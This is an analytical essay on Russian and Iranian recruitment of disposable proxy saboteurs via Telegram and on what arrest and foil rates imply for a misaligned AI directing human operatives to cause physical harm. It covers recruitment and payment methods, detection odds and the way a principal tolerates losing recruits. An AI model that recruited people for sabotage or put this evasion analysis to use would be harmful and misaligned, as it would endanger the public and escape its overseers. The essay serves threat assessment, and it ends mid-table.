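# What the arrest rates of proxy saboteurs imply for physical harm directed by AI

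## Disposable saboteurs and the argument from their arrests

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia has paid strangers in other countries to set fires, send parcel bombs, photograph military sites and deface monuments. Its intelligence services recruit many of them online, often on the messaging app Telegram, and few have any training. Iran hires criminals abroad for similar work. Both governments deny it. European police have arrested many of those involved, and Western officials tend to cite the arrests as a sign that the method works badly.

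The arrest record is relevant to artificial intelligence because an AI system with an aim in the physical world would face much the same problem as Russia's services did in 2022. It could send messages and money across a border, but it would have nobody there. If this method mostly ends in arrests for a state, an AI might do no better. Or the arrests might not matter, because police make them after the warehouse has burned down.

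### Why Russia turned to strangers

In the decade before it invaded Ukraine, Russia carried out only a handful of sabotage attacks in Europe, and officers of the GRU, its military intelligence service, carried them out themselves. *Quantity Has a Quality All of Its Own* (Grossfeld, 2025) gives as examples the explosions at ammunition depots in Bulgaria in 2011 and the Czech Republic in 2014. Russia also kept many intelligence officers in European embassies under diplomatic cover.

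By November 2022, European countries had expelled more than 600 Russian officials after the invasion of Ukraine, and MI5, Britain's domestic security service, judged over 400 of them to be spies. In *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update*, McCallum (2022) called the expulsions the most significant strategic blow to Russian intelligence in recent European history. Two years later his count of expulsions was above 750, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) reports that the count had reached 1,000 by October 2026 and that McCallum attributed Russia's reliance on volunteers and criminal proxies to those losses.

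Moscow demanded more from its intelligence services as their staff shrank. It wanted them to disrupt arms shipments to Ukraine and wear down Western support for the war, but European countries had stopped issuing visas and had closed their airspace to Russian airlines, which had also given spies cover jobs. Grossfeld adds that, apart from the expulsions, Russian services reward loyalty and activity more than results, and that recruiting in bulk lets corrupt officers skim money meant for agents. Such incentives could produce careless operations even with better recruits, which matters for any comparison with an AI.

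### From the offer to the payment

*‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’* (2024), an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP) and several partner newsrooms, shows how recruitment begins from the recruit's side. A reporter posed as a 26-year-old Estonian who was short of money and answered an advertisement from a Telegram channel with 550,000 subscribers and links to Wagner, the Russian mercenary group. The recruiter asked for his name, birthplace, location, identity document and military experience, then told him to film a practice task with a petrol bomb. Paid missions would follow, at $10,000 or more, paid in cryptocurrency only after the job. The recruiter named kinds of target but no address, and told the reporter to suggest one.

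The account was called "Privet Bot" ("Hi Bot"), but OCCRP concluded that a real person was writing to candidates and that only features such as the language menu ran automatically. Nobody has linked the account to a particular attack, but when reporters showed the transcript to officials at five European security agencies, four said it closely resembled cases they had handled.

Other descriptions differ mainly in that the recruiter sometimes makes the first approach. A Ukrainian cyber expert told Urbancik, in *Putin's secret terror in Germany*, that Russian services watch pro-Russian channels for sympathetic users, write to them, and later move the conversation to a more secure app. Telegram disputes part of this, and told her that only a channel's operators can identify its subscribers. A former deputy head of Czech foreign intelligence told Sahuquillo (2026), in *Students recruited via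 Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen*, that recruiters offer well-paid work to known criminals or people in personal difficulty, starting with a simple assignment. Photographing a railway line or carrying a package does no damage by itself. But such tasks help map weak points and gradually draw people into wider networks, according to *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI that drew on a workshop of police, academics and journalists.

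Pay rises with the seriousness of the task. Figures given at the workshop included a few dollars for graffiti, $400 for installing a camera and up to $10,000 for murder. Handlers often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer recruits in Western Europe. They also cheat recruits. An 18-year-old who burned an IKEA store in Vilnius in 2024 was promised €10,000 but received a used car. RUSI describes simple payment trails that lack the usual techniques for hiding cryptocurrency transfers, and interprets this as handlers choosing speed and ease over the recruits' safety.

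These methods are very different from those of the KGB, the Soviet security service. According to Grossfeld's account of its textbooks, KGB officers were supposed to study a candidate thoroughly, build personal rapport, stay in continuous contact, and watch more closely anyone who worked for money or under blackmail.

### Who is who in an operation

An arson attack in east London shows how the roles are divided. On the night of 20 March 2024, three men in their twenties set fire to a warehouse that held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment bound for Ukraine. They filmed the fire, and the video went to Dylan Earl, a young man whom Wagner had reached through Telegram and who had found others to carry out the attack. British investigators concluded that the three who lit the fire did not know they were working for Russia, Sahuquillo reports. Earl's fee was £9,000, and his handlers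 reportedly cut it because he had not waited for their final confirmation, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Uses Ex-Wagner Operatives to Recruit 'Disposable' Saboteurs in Europe* (2026).

The *principal* is the party whose aims an operation serves. In Earl's case that was the Russian state, but it could also be a human who uses an AI, or an AI acting on its own aims. A *handler* contacts, instructs and pays the recruit for the principal. The Wagner recruiters were Earl's handlers, and Earl was the handler for the men who set the fire. Such chains are normal. UNIAN's *Ціла піраміда*, a Ukrainian summary of New Yorker reporting, quotes a European intelligence official who put the average distance between a one-off agent and a career officer at three layers or more.

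Earl was also a *disposable agent*, a person with no formal tie to the principal, usually recruited online for pay, whom the principal is willing to lose. Sahuquillo cites one count in which 95% of 172 people involved in Russia-linked operations in Europe had no formal tie to Russian intelligence.

Some writers object to the word "disposable". An opinion piece in The Moscow Times (2026) argues that such operations are not new, and that Soviet services never recruited agents with the intention of disposing of them. Schuurman (2026), who studied 145 low-level agents, found that more than a third took part in several operations and over a quarter worked in several countries, so that they were "not merely disposable assets". Both objections count against the idea that a handler uses a recruit once and then forgets him. They count less against the narrower meaning used here, which is that the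 principal will tolerate the recruit's arrest, because a handler can use the same man for several jobs and still not mind much when police arrest him.

An *unwitting recruit* performs part of an operation without knowing its purpose. How much these recruits know varies. The London arsonists knew they were burning down a warehouse, but not for whom. LBC's *Inside Russia’s growing army of ‘disposable’ civilian agents recruited on Telegram* mentions cases at the other extreme, in Ukraine, where Russia tried to use children in suicide bombings without their knowledge. The difference matters for detection because people who believe the job is an innocent errand have no reason to refuse it or act furtively, whereas people who know it is a crime do, even if they don't know who ordered it.

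An *AI-directed operative* is a person who carries out physical tasks that an AI system has chosen and assigned, whether or not the person knows it. AI agents can already hire people for errands through marketplaces, though errands are not sabotage. Using AI in an operation does not make someone an AI-directed operative unless the AI chooses and assigns the task. LBC describes a 69-year-old man in Kharkiv whose Russian handler gave him AI-generated images that portrayed a Ukrainian commander as a collaborator, then arranged for him to receive a pistol, which failed to fire. The man was an ordinary disposable agent, because a human picked the victim and gave the order, while AI was used only to forge the images.

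AI-directed operatives could be working for a human or for the AI itself. In the first case, a human, perhaps an intelligence officer or a criminal, sets the aims and has an AI do the handler's job of writing to candidates, setting tasks and releasing payments. In the second, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, and it runs recruits for those aims. McCallum drew a similar distinction in his October 2026 speech. Reuters lists his worries about misuse, including would-be attackers who had used AI to improve their reconnaissance, and separately reports his view that AI is a risk in itself. According to Știrile ProTV's Romanian-language *Șeful MI5 avertizează că amenințările la adresa Marii Britanii au crescut*, his reason was that human history offers no experience of facing an actor able to out-think us.

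An arrest can have different consequences depending on who is behind the sabotage. A state that loses a recruit still has its embassies, its budget and a territory where its officers are safe from foreign police. Police can jail a human criminal with an AI handler. A misaligned AI has no body to jail, but it also has no safe territory, and the owner of the computers it runs on may switch it off after learning what it has been doing.

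### Two arguments from the same arrests

A force is *strategically weak* if it cannot make a lasting change to what a state, company or society can do. Strategic harm is harm that makes such a change. This standard is deliberately high. Burning a warehouse is a serious crime and may ruin the owner, but it is not strategic harm if the aid goes out from another warehouse the following week.

The argument that AI-directed operatives would be strategically weak runs as follows.

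1. Police catch most of the recruits whom states use in this way.
2. Most of those recruits are unskilled.
3. A force whose members are unskilled and mostly end up under arrest cannot do strategic harm.
4. An AI would have to rely on such a force.

Therefore an AI that worked through recruits would be strategically weak.

Much of the support for the claim that police catch most recruits comes from officials. Richard Moore, then head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, said of Russia's criminal proxies that "usually we are able to roll them up pretty effectively", according to OCCRP. Reuters reports that operations linked to Iran have led to more than 50 arrests in Britain. But an arrest total leaves out the people police never identified, so it can't show on its own what share of recruits they catch.

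There is plenty of anecdotal evidence that proxy saboteurs have little skill. Grossfeld mentions agents who rented equipment under their real names to photograph NATO sites, and who wrote their assignments on paper and then lost it. Asked whether Iran could mount complex attacks in Britain, perhaps with explosive drones, McCallum said that the limited ability of the criminals it hires holds it back, and that nothing seen there in recent years came close to that level, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful contraspionajului britanic avertizează că Rusia și Iranul intensifică operațiunile hibride*. The extent to which low skill limits the damage still needs testing, and it depends on how much skill the damage requires.

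The argument depends most on its third premise, which is also the hardest to support with arrest figures because it is a claim about effects. Grossfeld judges that the recent sabotage has produced "questionable results", with many attempts failing or quickly traced to those responsible. But HotNews.ro reports that an alleged plot against RAF Fairford, an English air base from which American bombers had struck Iran, led President Trump to withdraw the aircraft. The British prime minister thought Tehran was very probably responsible, which Tehran denied. Whether such an episode counts as strategic harm depends on how long the aircraft stay away and what their absence prevents. Attacks on infrastructure and the theft or hosting of computer hardware test this premise best, because one can ask what the target could no longer do afterwards and for how long.

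The fourth premise is the first to involve AI, and the European record cannot establish it. Russia turned to strangers because it had lost its officers. The comparison is natural because an AI has no officers either, but it might find different people or handle the same people differently.

The rival argument starts from the same arrests.

1. Some aims need only one success.
2. Arrest usually comes too late to prevent that success.
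3. The principal loses little when police catch a recruit.

Therefore a principal can do strategic harm through people who nearly all end up in custody.

Someone can hold this view and still accept every arrest figure in the first argument, along with the recruits' incompetence. They dispute the third premise of the argument for weakness, that recruits who are unskilled and get caught are harmless. They conclude only that such harm is possible, and don't estimate how likely it is.

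Whether an untrained person could deliver the single success that some aims may need is partly a matter of probability. Many poor attempts can add up to a good chance that one works, if the attempts are independent and the principal can keep making them. Testing the claim about timing requires separating arrests that stopped an attack from arrests that followed one. The first reports do not obviously favour the rival argument. According to The Moscow Times, the Financial Times found that police and security services had thwarted more plots than the recruits had carried out.

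There is fairly direct evidence that Russia loses little when its saboteurs are arrested. Schuurman told The New Yorker, in remarks that UNIAN reproduces, that an operation costs a few thousand euros and uses people Russia does not mind losing, and that European investigators spend months on it while Russia moves on to the next one. Workshop participants told RUSI that even failed attacks spread fear and use up police time. Both effects help a government that wants support for Ukraine to feel burdensome. But an AI that needed a particular machine moved or cable cut would gain nothing from public fear, and police who obtained the recruit's phone might be able to trace the AI through it.

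## What the arrest figures measure

The argument for weakness starts from the claim that police catch most of the people states recruit this way. Researchers and security services have published fairly careful counts of the people police have arrested or identified. The main problem with the arrest figures is that there is no reliable estimate of how many people took part.

### Four rates

Someone who claims that the police are winning, or losing, could have any of four rates in mind. The *capture rate* is the share of people who took part in operations whom police arrest, at any time. The *incident arrest rate* is the share of incidents for which police arrest at least one person. The *foil rate* is the share of planned attacks that the authorities stop before they do their damage. The *clearance rate*, a term from ordinary police statistics, is the share of all recorded incidents that police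 solve, whoever was behind them. (German police treat a case as solved once they have a suspect, so a cleared case need not involve an arrest.)

The capture rate, the incident arrest rate and the foil rate can differ a great deal. Suppose that a foreign service organises ten attacks in a year and uses three new people for each. Police stop two of the attacks in time and arrest all six people involved. The other eight attacks go ahead, and police later arrest one person for each of four of them and nobody for the other four. The capture rate is 33%, because police arrested 10 of the 30 people. The incident arrest rate is 60%, because six of the ten incidents led to an arrest. The foil rate is 20%, because police stopped two of the ten attacks.

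Suppose the police also keep a list of suspicious fires and cut cables. It contains the eight completed attacks and 32 other incidents that had nothing to do with the foreign service, and police find a suspect for six of those 32. The clearance rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. A minister who quoted the 60% and a critic who quoted the 20% would both be giving accurate figures for the same year.

### What researchers and police have counted

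A widely cited count of incidents and perpetrators first appeared in *Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague and GLOBSEC, a think tank in Bratislava. According to Vlasenko's *Russia maintains network for hybrid warfare in Europe* (2025), it counted 110 incidents up to July 2025. Recruits carried out 89 of them, and the authorities foiled the other 21. It also counted 131 perpetrators. ICCT's February 2026 update, *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus*, raised the totals to 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators.

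ICCT includes an incident only if a completed investigation or other evidence lets it attribute the incident "confidently" to Moscow, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026). That rule keeps out accidents and ordinary crimes, but it also means that incidents can enter the count long after they happen. Of the 41 incidents the update added, 29 happened in the period the first report covered, 20 of them in 2024. So the first report missed at least a fifth of the incidents in that period (29 of 139), and more will presumably surface. Only twelve of the 41 took place after the middle of 2025, but The Insider's *Number of Russia-linked hybrid attacks in Europe has increased sharply since mid-2025* treats them all as the product of five months and infers that the campaign sped up.

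A looser rule for counting incidents gives a very different total. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also tracks drone sightings, signal jamming and damage to undersea infrastructure, and The Moscow Times cites a figure of more than 120 such incidents in about a year. Even under ICCT's stricter rule, the incidents vary a lot in seriousness, and include both an explosion on a Polish railway line in November 2025 and a man sticking pro-Russian posters on the Arc de Triomphe.

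Bart Schuurman of Leiden University counts people rather than incidents. *Russia's disposable agents* (Schuurman, 2025) covers 127 people, and the version published the following year as *Russia's low-level agents* covers 145. His dataset presumably overlaps a good deal with ICCT's, since both cover Russian operations in Europe from 2022 onwards, so adding their figures together would be a mistake.

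The third set of numbers comes from Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW), which opened 69 espionage investigations in 2024 and 2025, as many as in the whole period from 1991 to 2023. Since the invasion of Ukraine, it has named 91 people as suspects, charged 82 and detained 62. Not all of them are saboteurs. The agency's examples include a Pole who moved in parliamentary circles and a man who worked under diplomatic cover. The 62 detentions and the 69 investigations cover different periods, so dividing one by the other does not give a meaningful rate.

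### How many of them are in custody

ICCT's figure of 172 perpetrators counts people it has identified, not people arrested, and its update gives no total for those in custody. Some are certainly free. In September 2025 Serbian police arrested eleven men over a series of provocations in France and Germany, which included leaving severed pigs' heads outside mosques in and around Paris. A twelfth man, who had reportedly trained them, is still at large. The three Ukrainians who blew up the Polish railway line went straight back to Belarus.

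The five recent cases that ICCT picks out as the most important give a rough idea of the proportion arrested. They involve 25 people, and police have arrested 21 of them, or 84%. But these cases were not chosen at random, so the proportion for all 172 could be quite different.

The Polish figures are better for this purpose. The ABW has detained 62 people, which is 76% of the 82 charged and 68% of all 91 suspects. The figures also put an upper limit on something close to the incident arrest rate, the share of investigations with someone in detention. The agency reported 88 new investigations from 2022 to 2025 (6, 13, 21 and 48 by year), so even if each of the 62 detained people had been alone in his case, that share could be no more than 70%. The real share must be lower because some cases involve groups. In May 2024, for example, the agency reported arresting three people together for arson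 attacks. But over half of the investigations began in 2025, and some of those may yet lead to arrests.

These high percentages would be much the same if police caught very few recruits, so they are weak evidence that police catch most of them.

### The selection effect

Suppose that 100 people carry out tasks for a foreign service. Police arrest 30 of them, investigators identify another five who have left the country, and nobody ever identifies the remaining 65. A researcher who collects cases from court records and the press will find only the 35 identified people and calculate an arrest rate of 86%, when the true rate is 30%.

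The 86% is also almost useless for telling good policing from bad, because it compares the people police caught only with the fugitives they can name, and leaves out everyone who hasn't been identified. The figure would be the same if police had caught 60 people and named ten more, or caught six and named one more.

Statisticians call this a selection effect, meaning that the way cases enter the data depends on what is being measured. The dependence is strong here because investigators often learn that Russia was behind a fire by arresting the person who lit it and reading the handler's messages on his phone. If they arrest nobody, the fire may remain unexplained. ICCT notes that many incidents become public only when an investigation has ended or new evidence has appeared. The selection effect therefore applies to incidents as well as people, and it would inflate any estimate, from the same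 dataset, of the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

ICCT's totals suggest that some participants are missing from its data. It reports that roughly 90% of the perpetrators acted with at least one other person, often in larger groups, yet it counts only 172 perpetrators for 151 incidents. Some of the difference arises because handlers use the same people repeatedly. But that seems unlikely to account for all of it, and the most likely explanation for the rest is that for many incidents ICCT has the name of only one participant, or of none.

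Group work also makes the two arrest rates differ. If police have a 30% chance of catching each person, independently, they have a 66% chance of catching at least one member of a group of three (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66). In practice the chances are not independent, since one man's phone can lead police to his friends. This brings the two rates closer together but does not make them equal, so readers can infer little from an arrest in an arson case about how many of the arsonists escaped.

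The people in the datasets probably differ from those outside them. Around half of the perpetrators in ICCT's dataset did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled there for the job and left at once, which ICCT thinks makes capture less likely. If so, travellers must be more common among the unidentified than among the 172. People who take on several jobs, however, are overrepresented in the datasets, because each job gives police another chance to catch them. Reuse of agents may well be less common among all recruits than Schuurman found.

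Riehle (2026), in *Dismissing Russian Agents as ‘Disposable’ Misses How Espionage Works*, draws a more worrying conclusion from the same gap. He thinks attention to caught recruits distracts from unidentified ones who are moving on to harder tasks. His example is Masaji Shii, one of the Japanese prisoners of war whom Soviet intelligence recruited and sent home after 1945. The US Army discovered the programme, interviewed returning prisoners and turned some of them against their handlers. Shii nevertheless got a job as a linguist with the Army's own counterintelligence corps and became a damaging agent. One case from the 1950s can't show that there are many such people in Europe now, but anyone who judged the Soviet programme by the recruits the Army had found would have left out Shii.

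The datasets may also leave out saboteurs whom police caught, which would make the arrest rate look too low. In March 2026 Dutch police arrested four teenagers after a small explosion outside a synagogue in Rotterdam. DutchNews.nl's *Foreign governments are “turning to ordinary citizens as agents”* (2026) reports that the justice minister said someone had probably recruited them, possibly Iran. If investigators never establish who did, any careful list of state-backed saboteurs will omit the four. I doubt that such omissions could outweigh the fires and cut cables for which there is no suspect at all, but nobody has measured either group.

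### Germany's unsolved cases

German figures give some idea of how many incidents may remain unexplained. The Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) registered 321 suspected acts of sabotage in 2025, according to Clean Energy Wire's *German police records hundreds of sabotage acts against critical infrastructure including energy* (2026). ICCT adds that investigators rarely identify the perpetrators in these cases. For the four years from February 2022, ICCT attributes only 15 incidents in Germany to Russia.

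The BKA's list covers suspicious incidents at railways, power lines, waterworks, police stations and similar sites, whatever the motive, so the other 300 or so should not be treated as unsolved Russian attacks. In North Rhine-Westphalia, the state with the most cases, the interior ministry blames left-wing militants for 425 of the 445 attacks on the electricity network since 2019, according to osna.fm's *Germany Faces Surging Critical‑Infrastructure Sabotage, Majority Linked to Ultra‑Left Militants*. The German total excludes drone sightings, although The Moscow Times describes it as including them. The BKA counted 1,289 of those separately, according to Freie Deutsche Presse's *Vertrauliche BKA-Analyse zählt mehr als 320 Sabotage-Verdachtsfälle in 2025* (2026).

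The BKA's narrower count of sabotage against transport in Germany helps a little. It rose from 58 acts in 2024 to 93 in 2025. The same analysis included, for the first time, the offence of acting as a sabotage agent, which requires a foreign power to have ordered the act. There were twelve such cases, equal to about 13% of the 93, according to finanzen.at's *Bundeskriminalamt meldet mehr Sabotage gegen Verkehrswege* (2026). If Russia were behind even a tenth of the 321 suspected cases, that would be 32 in one year, about twice as many as ICCT has been able to attribute to it in Germany in four years. The tenth is a guess, but even a moderate guess implies that most Russian sabotage in Germany is missing from the datasets.

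The number of suspected cases also depends on how hard the authorities look. In October 2025 the BKA set up a central office to collect reports from the German states, so totals from before and after that date may not be comparable. According to FinanzNachrichten's *BKA-Lagebild* (2026), the authorities had registered more than 165 further cases by the end of August 2026, a slower pace than in 2025.

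Clearance rates for ordinary crime are another check on the arrest figures. The newspaper junge Welt reports that German police cleared 57.9% of all recorded offences in 2025 and that courts convict only about 30% of suspects. The clearance rate includes many crimes in which the victim knows the offender. Arson by a stranger should be harder than average to solve, because the fire destroys evidence and the arsonist has no connection to the owner of the building. It should be harder still when the arsonist is a paid recruit who has travelled from another country. Intelligence services put far more effort into suspected state sabotage than police can put into a burnt-out car, which could partly offset the difficulty. Still, a true capture rate of around 80% would mean that the authorities do much better against strangers hired from abroad than German police do against crime in general, and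 the selection effect is a simpler explanation for numbers that high.

### Are civilians harder to catch than spies?

Youssef Ait Daoud, who runs intelligence on national threats for a Dutch police unit, told Politico in March 2026 that the offer a recruit receives may not mention a government. DutchNews.nl quotes his example: "Do you want to set fire to something for €5,000?"

Some outlets took the interview to mean that civilian recruits are harder to catch than professional spies. The Ukrainian site Hvylya wrote that civilians leave few traces and operate outside the networks that security services already watch. Ait Daoud himself compared the recruits with terrorists. According to Digi24's *Cei mai noi spioni ai lui Putin pot fi cunoscuți de-ai tăi*, he said terrorists usually have an ideology, move in particular circles and look for guns or explosives, all of which is visible. Police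 have much less to notice about someone who needs money and owns a petrol can.

The comparison with spies is plausible for spotting people before an attack. A security service can get a list of the diplomats at a foreign embassy and follow the ones it suspects, but no such list exists for people who might accept €5,000 from a stranger. After an attack, amateurs may be easier to catch than professionals, because they often don't know how to avoid cameras. Ait Daoud's remarks are therefore a reason to expect a low foil rate, but weaker evidence about the capture rate.

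Under the Netherlands' new espionage law, Hvylya explains, prosecutors must prove that a suspect knowingly acted for a foreign state. Police could therefore arrest an unwitting recruit for arson and a court could convict him, but the case might never appear in a count of foreign sabotage.

### How far the foil rate can move

In ICCT's first report, 21 of 110 plots (19%) were foiled, the only foil rate that can be calculated from these datasets. Two kinds of missing case skew this rate in opposite directions.

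Security services often don't disclose plots they have stopped. Vlasenko reports that ICCT and GLOBSEC thought the real number of foiled plots was probably "significantly higher" than 21. Poland's ABW confirms that it kept most of its counterintelligence operations secret, and that it stopped some hostile operations with entry bans and expulsions, which produce no trial for a researcher to find. Counting such cases would raise the foil rate, though counting completed attacks that nobody has traced to Russia would lower it.

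Dividing the 21 known foiled plots by the share of foiled plots that become public gives an estimate of all foiled plots. Dividing the 89 known completed attacks by the share of completed attacks that researchers attribute gives an estimate of all completed attacks. The foil rate is the first estimate divided by the sum of the two. The shares below are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

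| Foiled plots that become public | Completed attacks attributed to Russia | Foiled plots | Completed attacks | Foil rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | All | 21 | 89 | 19% |
| Half | All | 42 | 89 | 32% |
| All | A third | 21 | 267 | 7% |
| Half | A third | 42 | 267 | 14% |
| A quarter | All | 84 | 89 | 49% |

Only the ratio between the two shares affects the answer. If half of the foiled plots and half of the completed attacks were missing, the rate would still be 19%. So general warnings that some cases are not public do not help much. According to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Defence Minister Yeşilgöz warns of Russian sabotage in the Netherlands* (2026), the Dutch defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, told parliament in September 2026 that "much more is happening than you know". We cannot learn anything about the foil rate from that without knowing whether the hidden cases are mainly plots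 that the authorities stopped or attacks that they did not.

The numbers are so small that the foil rate also depends on how individual cases are classified. In September 2024 two men travelled from Spain to Lithuania to burn military equipment meant for Ukraine and failed to set it alight. The attack did no damage, but it is unclear whether anyone foiled it. Reclassifying five such cases would change the foil rate by four to five percentage points.

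The table also shows how many foiled plots it would take to reconcile ICCT's figures with the Financial Times finding that police and security services had thwarted more plots than recruits had carried out. With 89 completed attacks, the authorities would need to have foiled at least 90 plots, and the public would have heard of fewer than one in four of them. That is possible, given how much the ABW keeps secret. But if researchers have attributed only a third of the completed attacks, the authorities would need to have foiled more than 267 plots and kept over 90% of them out of the public record.

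## Arrests before the act and arrests after it

Officials usually add together arrests made before an attack and arrests made after it. Only the earlier arrests prevent the attack itself, though an arrest made after a warehouse has burned may prevent the next attack.

Israel and Ukraine are the best places to look for arrests made before the act. Iran has recruited large numbers of people in Israel, as Russia has in Ukraine, and the authorities in both countries publish a fair amount about the plots they stop.

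### How recruiting strangers gives a plot away

A handler who recruits online has to tell many people that he is looking for someone. Reporters from Vot Tak, a Russian-language news outlet, found about 10,000 almost identical job adverts on Telegram on a single day in May, according to OKO.press' *Podpalacze Europy. Jak sieć rosyjskich werbowników wyszła poza granice Ukrainy*. Most gave the same contact, a user called "Jan Pol". Iranian handlers also send messages to Israelis in bulk, according to Ynetnews' *Small jobs, quick cash*.

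Some people who see such messages will report them. Suppose each has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. If a handler writes to 100 people, there is a 63% chance that at least one reports the message (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), and with 500 people the chance is over 99%. Anyone who recruits on this scale, whether an intelligence officer or an AI, should assume that the police have seen the messages.

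But seeing the advert does not stop the attack, because police need to find the person who accepted the job, and people who turned it down usually don't know who that is. They can give police the name of a Telegram account, but accounts are easy to replace. (Jan Pol's account used an Afghan phone number, and its last messages in Persian dated from 2019.)

One solution is for an officer to pose as a recruit and accept a job. This is easy, because recruiters hardly check anyone. Participants in RUSI's workshop who had contacted recruiters undercover said the recruiters asked only for a passport copy or a few personal details, which they did not verify, and then offered a list of tasks to choose from. A Vot Tak reporter who posed as a Ukrainian living in Lithuania was soon offered $1,500 to burn a NATO vehicle there. An undercover officer could learn the intended target in the same way, and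 in a bomb plot might also learn where the explosives were. However, each officer ties up only one job, so a handler with plenty of genuine applicants can tolerate a few fake ones.

Undercover work also makes official totals harder to interpret. Russia's National Antiterrorism Committee said in May 2026 that the authorities had prevented 78 attacks since the start of the year. Some experts say Russian officers pose as Ukrainian recruiters, offer people money for sabotage and arrest those who agree, according to ABC Color's *Rusia frustró 78 atentados terroristas desde comienzos de año* (2026). Such arrests raise the number of foiled plots without stopping anything Ukraine had planned.

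The calculation above depends on people reporting what they see, and many who refuse a job don't report it. The Jerusalem Post's *Six Israelis, including IDF soldier, arrested on suspicion of spying for Iran* describes an indictment from December 2026 in which one recruit asked a woman he knew to film the coast at Eilat. She recognised the place as a military base and refused. The recruits also refused some tasks but allegedly stayed in touch with the handler. When one of them said a request to photograph an airport was clearly Iranian espionage, another allegedly replied that they should ask for more money. In a separate case, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il reports that eight soldiers are suspected of knowing what two colleagues were doing for Iran and not reporting it.

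Handlers can also make a report less likely by lying about who they are. The Security Service of Ukraine (SSU or SBU) says that in 2026 it and the police uncovered dozens of attempts by Russian officers to recruit people while posing as Ukrainian officials. The officers send the target a fake summons, then offer to drop the case in return for a favour. In LB.ua's *The SBU chat-bot on recruitment attempts has already received over 18,000 reports* (2026), Olena Semykina, an adviser to the SSU's acting head, describes a version aimed at people over 70. The caller says that a soldier is a traitor and asks the pensioner to leave a package under the soldier's car. One retired serviceman could not believe, even after his arrest, that he had not been working for his own country. Someone who thinks the authorities made the call has no reason to report it.

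### Reporting by chatbot

Ukraine has tried to raise the share of people who report suspected recruitment attempts. In December 2024 the SSU launched a Telegram chatbot for these reports called "Burn the FSB Agent" (the FSB is Russia's Federal Security Service). It had received more than 1,300 reports within a few months, according to CEPA, an American think tank, and over 18,000 by February 2026. SSU officers and police also visit schools and hand out their phone numbers. In the Ternopil region a student contacted a juvenile police officer a few days after one of these visits, and Semykina says the student's report prevented a crime and identified the handler. According to Euromaidan Press' *From “easy money” to murder* (2026), police told the Ukrainian outlet Babel that 260 children had come forward after being approached and that their reports helped prevent attacks.

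Poland's Internal Security Agency (ABW) launched its own chatbot for reporting sabotage in December 2025. Reports can be anonymous, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland’s Internal Security Agency launches chatbot to report acts of sabotage* (2025). The ABW offers the service in Polish, English, Ukrainian and Russian, which matters because many of the people recruited for sabotage in Poland are Ukrainians.

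The 18,000 reports in Ukraine amount to about 1,300 a month, far more than the number of attacks, so most of them can't concern a separate plot. Russian figures give some idea of how many might be useful. The FSB's hotline took almost 147,000 calls in 2025, and the agency found significant information in nearly 16,000 of them, or 11%, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s FSB Says Tip-Offs Climbed to Almost 150K in 2025* (2026). If the same share of the Ukrainian chatbot's reports were useful, there would have been about 2,000 useful reports in 14 months. That would be a lot of help, but officers would have had to read all 18,000 to find them.

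A principal could exploit this by creating work for the police. In *Szef ABW wskazuje niepokojący trend*, the head of the ABW told Rzeczpospolita that the Russians may have expected many small, seemingly chaotic acts to distract the security services and hide the real targets.

### Iran's recruits in Israel

Israeli police have arrested nearly 100 Israelis in two years on suspicion of working for Iran, Shalev (2026) reported in October for the Israeli site mako. They include a 72-year-old man and a 13-year-old boy whom a handler had asked to photograph an air-defence battery. Handlers asked some recruits to help attack senior politicians, including Benjamin Netanyahu and the former prime minister Naftali Bennett, but none of those plots succeeded.

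The Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, says it thwarted 120 Iranian espionage incidents in 2025. According to an opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, attempts at recruitment rose by 400% on the previous year, and prosecutors indicted about 25 people for the incidents. That is nearly five incidents for each person indicted, so either an "incident" is much smaller than a plot, or most incidents ended without charges. The total also leaves out any incidents the Shin Bet failed to thwart. Investigators believe some suspects are still at large, according to Fox News' *Fmr Mossad counterterrorism head discusses Israeli intelligence on Iran*.

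These cases are also hard to call thwarted because recruits have often done several jobs before they are caught. Iranian handlers usually start with small tasks and work up to violent ones, which gives police time to find a recruit before he hurts anyone. The young Israelis in the December indictment were in contact with their handler during October and November, and police arrested them in November. By then they had allegedly filmed the naval base at Eilat, buried two bags of chlorine and filmed the home of a researcher who specialised in Iran. The handler had promised a couple among them $3,000 if they found the researcher himself. If the plan was to kill him, the arrests came in time, but the handler already had the video of his building.

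Sometimes the delay is much longer. NEWSru.co.il reports that police arrested suspects in March 2026 for tasks they had allegedly carried out as minors, before their military service. It also reports that the two soldiers whose colleagues kept quiet, both aircraft technicians, are accused of sending their handler fighter-jet training material, which an arrest can't get back.

The Israeli record is therefore encouraging about assassination but much less so about spying. Even for assassination, arrests may not fully explain the record. The two technicians told investigators that the handler broke off contact because they would not do jobs involving weapons. They then tried to get back in touch because they wanted the money. If many recruits will take photographs but won't shoot anyone, Iran would have had trouble killing its targets even if the Shin Bet had made no arrests.

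### Russia's recruits in Ukraine

Ukraine publishes counts of both the attacks it stopped and those it did not. Unattributed cases should affect these counts less than they affect the European data, because Ukrainian police record the burning of an army vehicle whether or not they know who ordered it. *Over 30 terrorist attacks and 11 poisonings of military personnel*, by Kravchenko, gives police figures for terrorist acts that Russia organised through Ukrainian recruits. The SSU's *‘The FSB will become anyone to make you a traitor’* gives a broader count of sabotage and terrorism for 2026, with over 300 acts recorded, 249 solved and 84 prevented. According to Kyiv Post, the head of the national police said that since the beginning of 2026 his officers had recorded six killings or attempted killings of servicemen that were ordered through Telegram, only one of which they stopped in time.

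| What was counted | Not prevented | Prevented | Share prevented | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
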